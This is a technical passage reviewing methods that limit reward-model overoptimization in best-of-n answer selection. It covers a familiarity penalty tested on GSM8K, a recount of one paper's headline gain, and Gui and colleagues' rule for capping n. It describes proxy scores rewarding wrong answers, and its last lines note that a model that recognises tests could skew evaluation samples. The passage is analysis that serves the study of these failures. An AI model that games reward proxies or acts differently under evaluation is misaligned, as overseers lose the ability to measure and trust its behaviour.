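On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% compares the new peak with the old accuracy at 512 candidates. Comparing both at 512 gives 13%. On the other two tasks, selection did better without the reward model at all, so those results are better evidence about OASST than about the penalty.

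The internal features matter, since accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was at most 74.9% when the network learned to reproduce a random network's features instead. A more powerful predictor reproduced the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it was too accurate on unusual text.

Some of the gain from the penalty may come from enforcing the required format, which a developer could do with a simple filter. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong answer that ignored the format ranked first of 1,000 by score and 996th after the penalty, while a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

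The paper criticises Huang and colleagues' method as too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. But a familiarity penalty also counts against an excellent answer that is unlike the rest of the pool. The main trials used a weak reward model, so they don't show how much harm this does when the reward model is good. The penalty also can't catch ordinary-looking answers whose scores are too high by chance, so regressional losses remain.

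### A cap only where the top scores are bad

In Gui and colleagues' method, a developer marks a sample of answers as right or wrong and checks whether the top-scoring eighth are less accurate than average. If they are, the developer caps the n in best-of-n at the value that works best on that sample. Otherwise, the developer leaves n unchanged.

In their trials on held-out questions, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points where the top scores were bad. These figures are consistent with the cap helping in about one trial in eleven and having no effect in the rest. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in roughly the same share of pairings. Gui and colleagues found the cap competitive with soft best-of-n, which weakens selection everywhere.

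The cap does no harm when the proxy is good, unless an unlucky sample triggers it by mistake. It works against both regressional and extremal failures, and the developer does not need to know which is present. But it requires marked answers for each combination of task, reward model and base model. The sample must also resemble the outputs users will get, and it may not if the model recognises tests.
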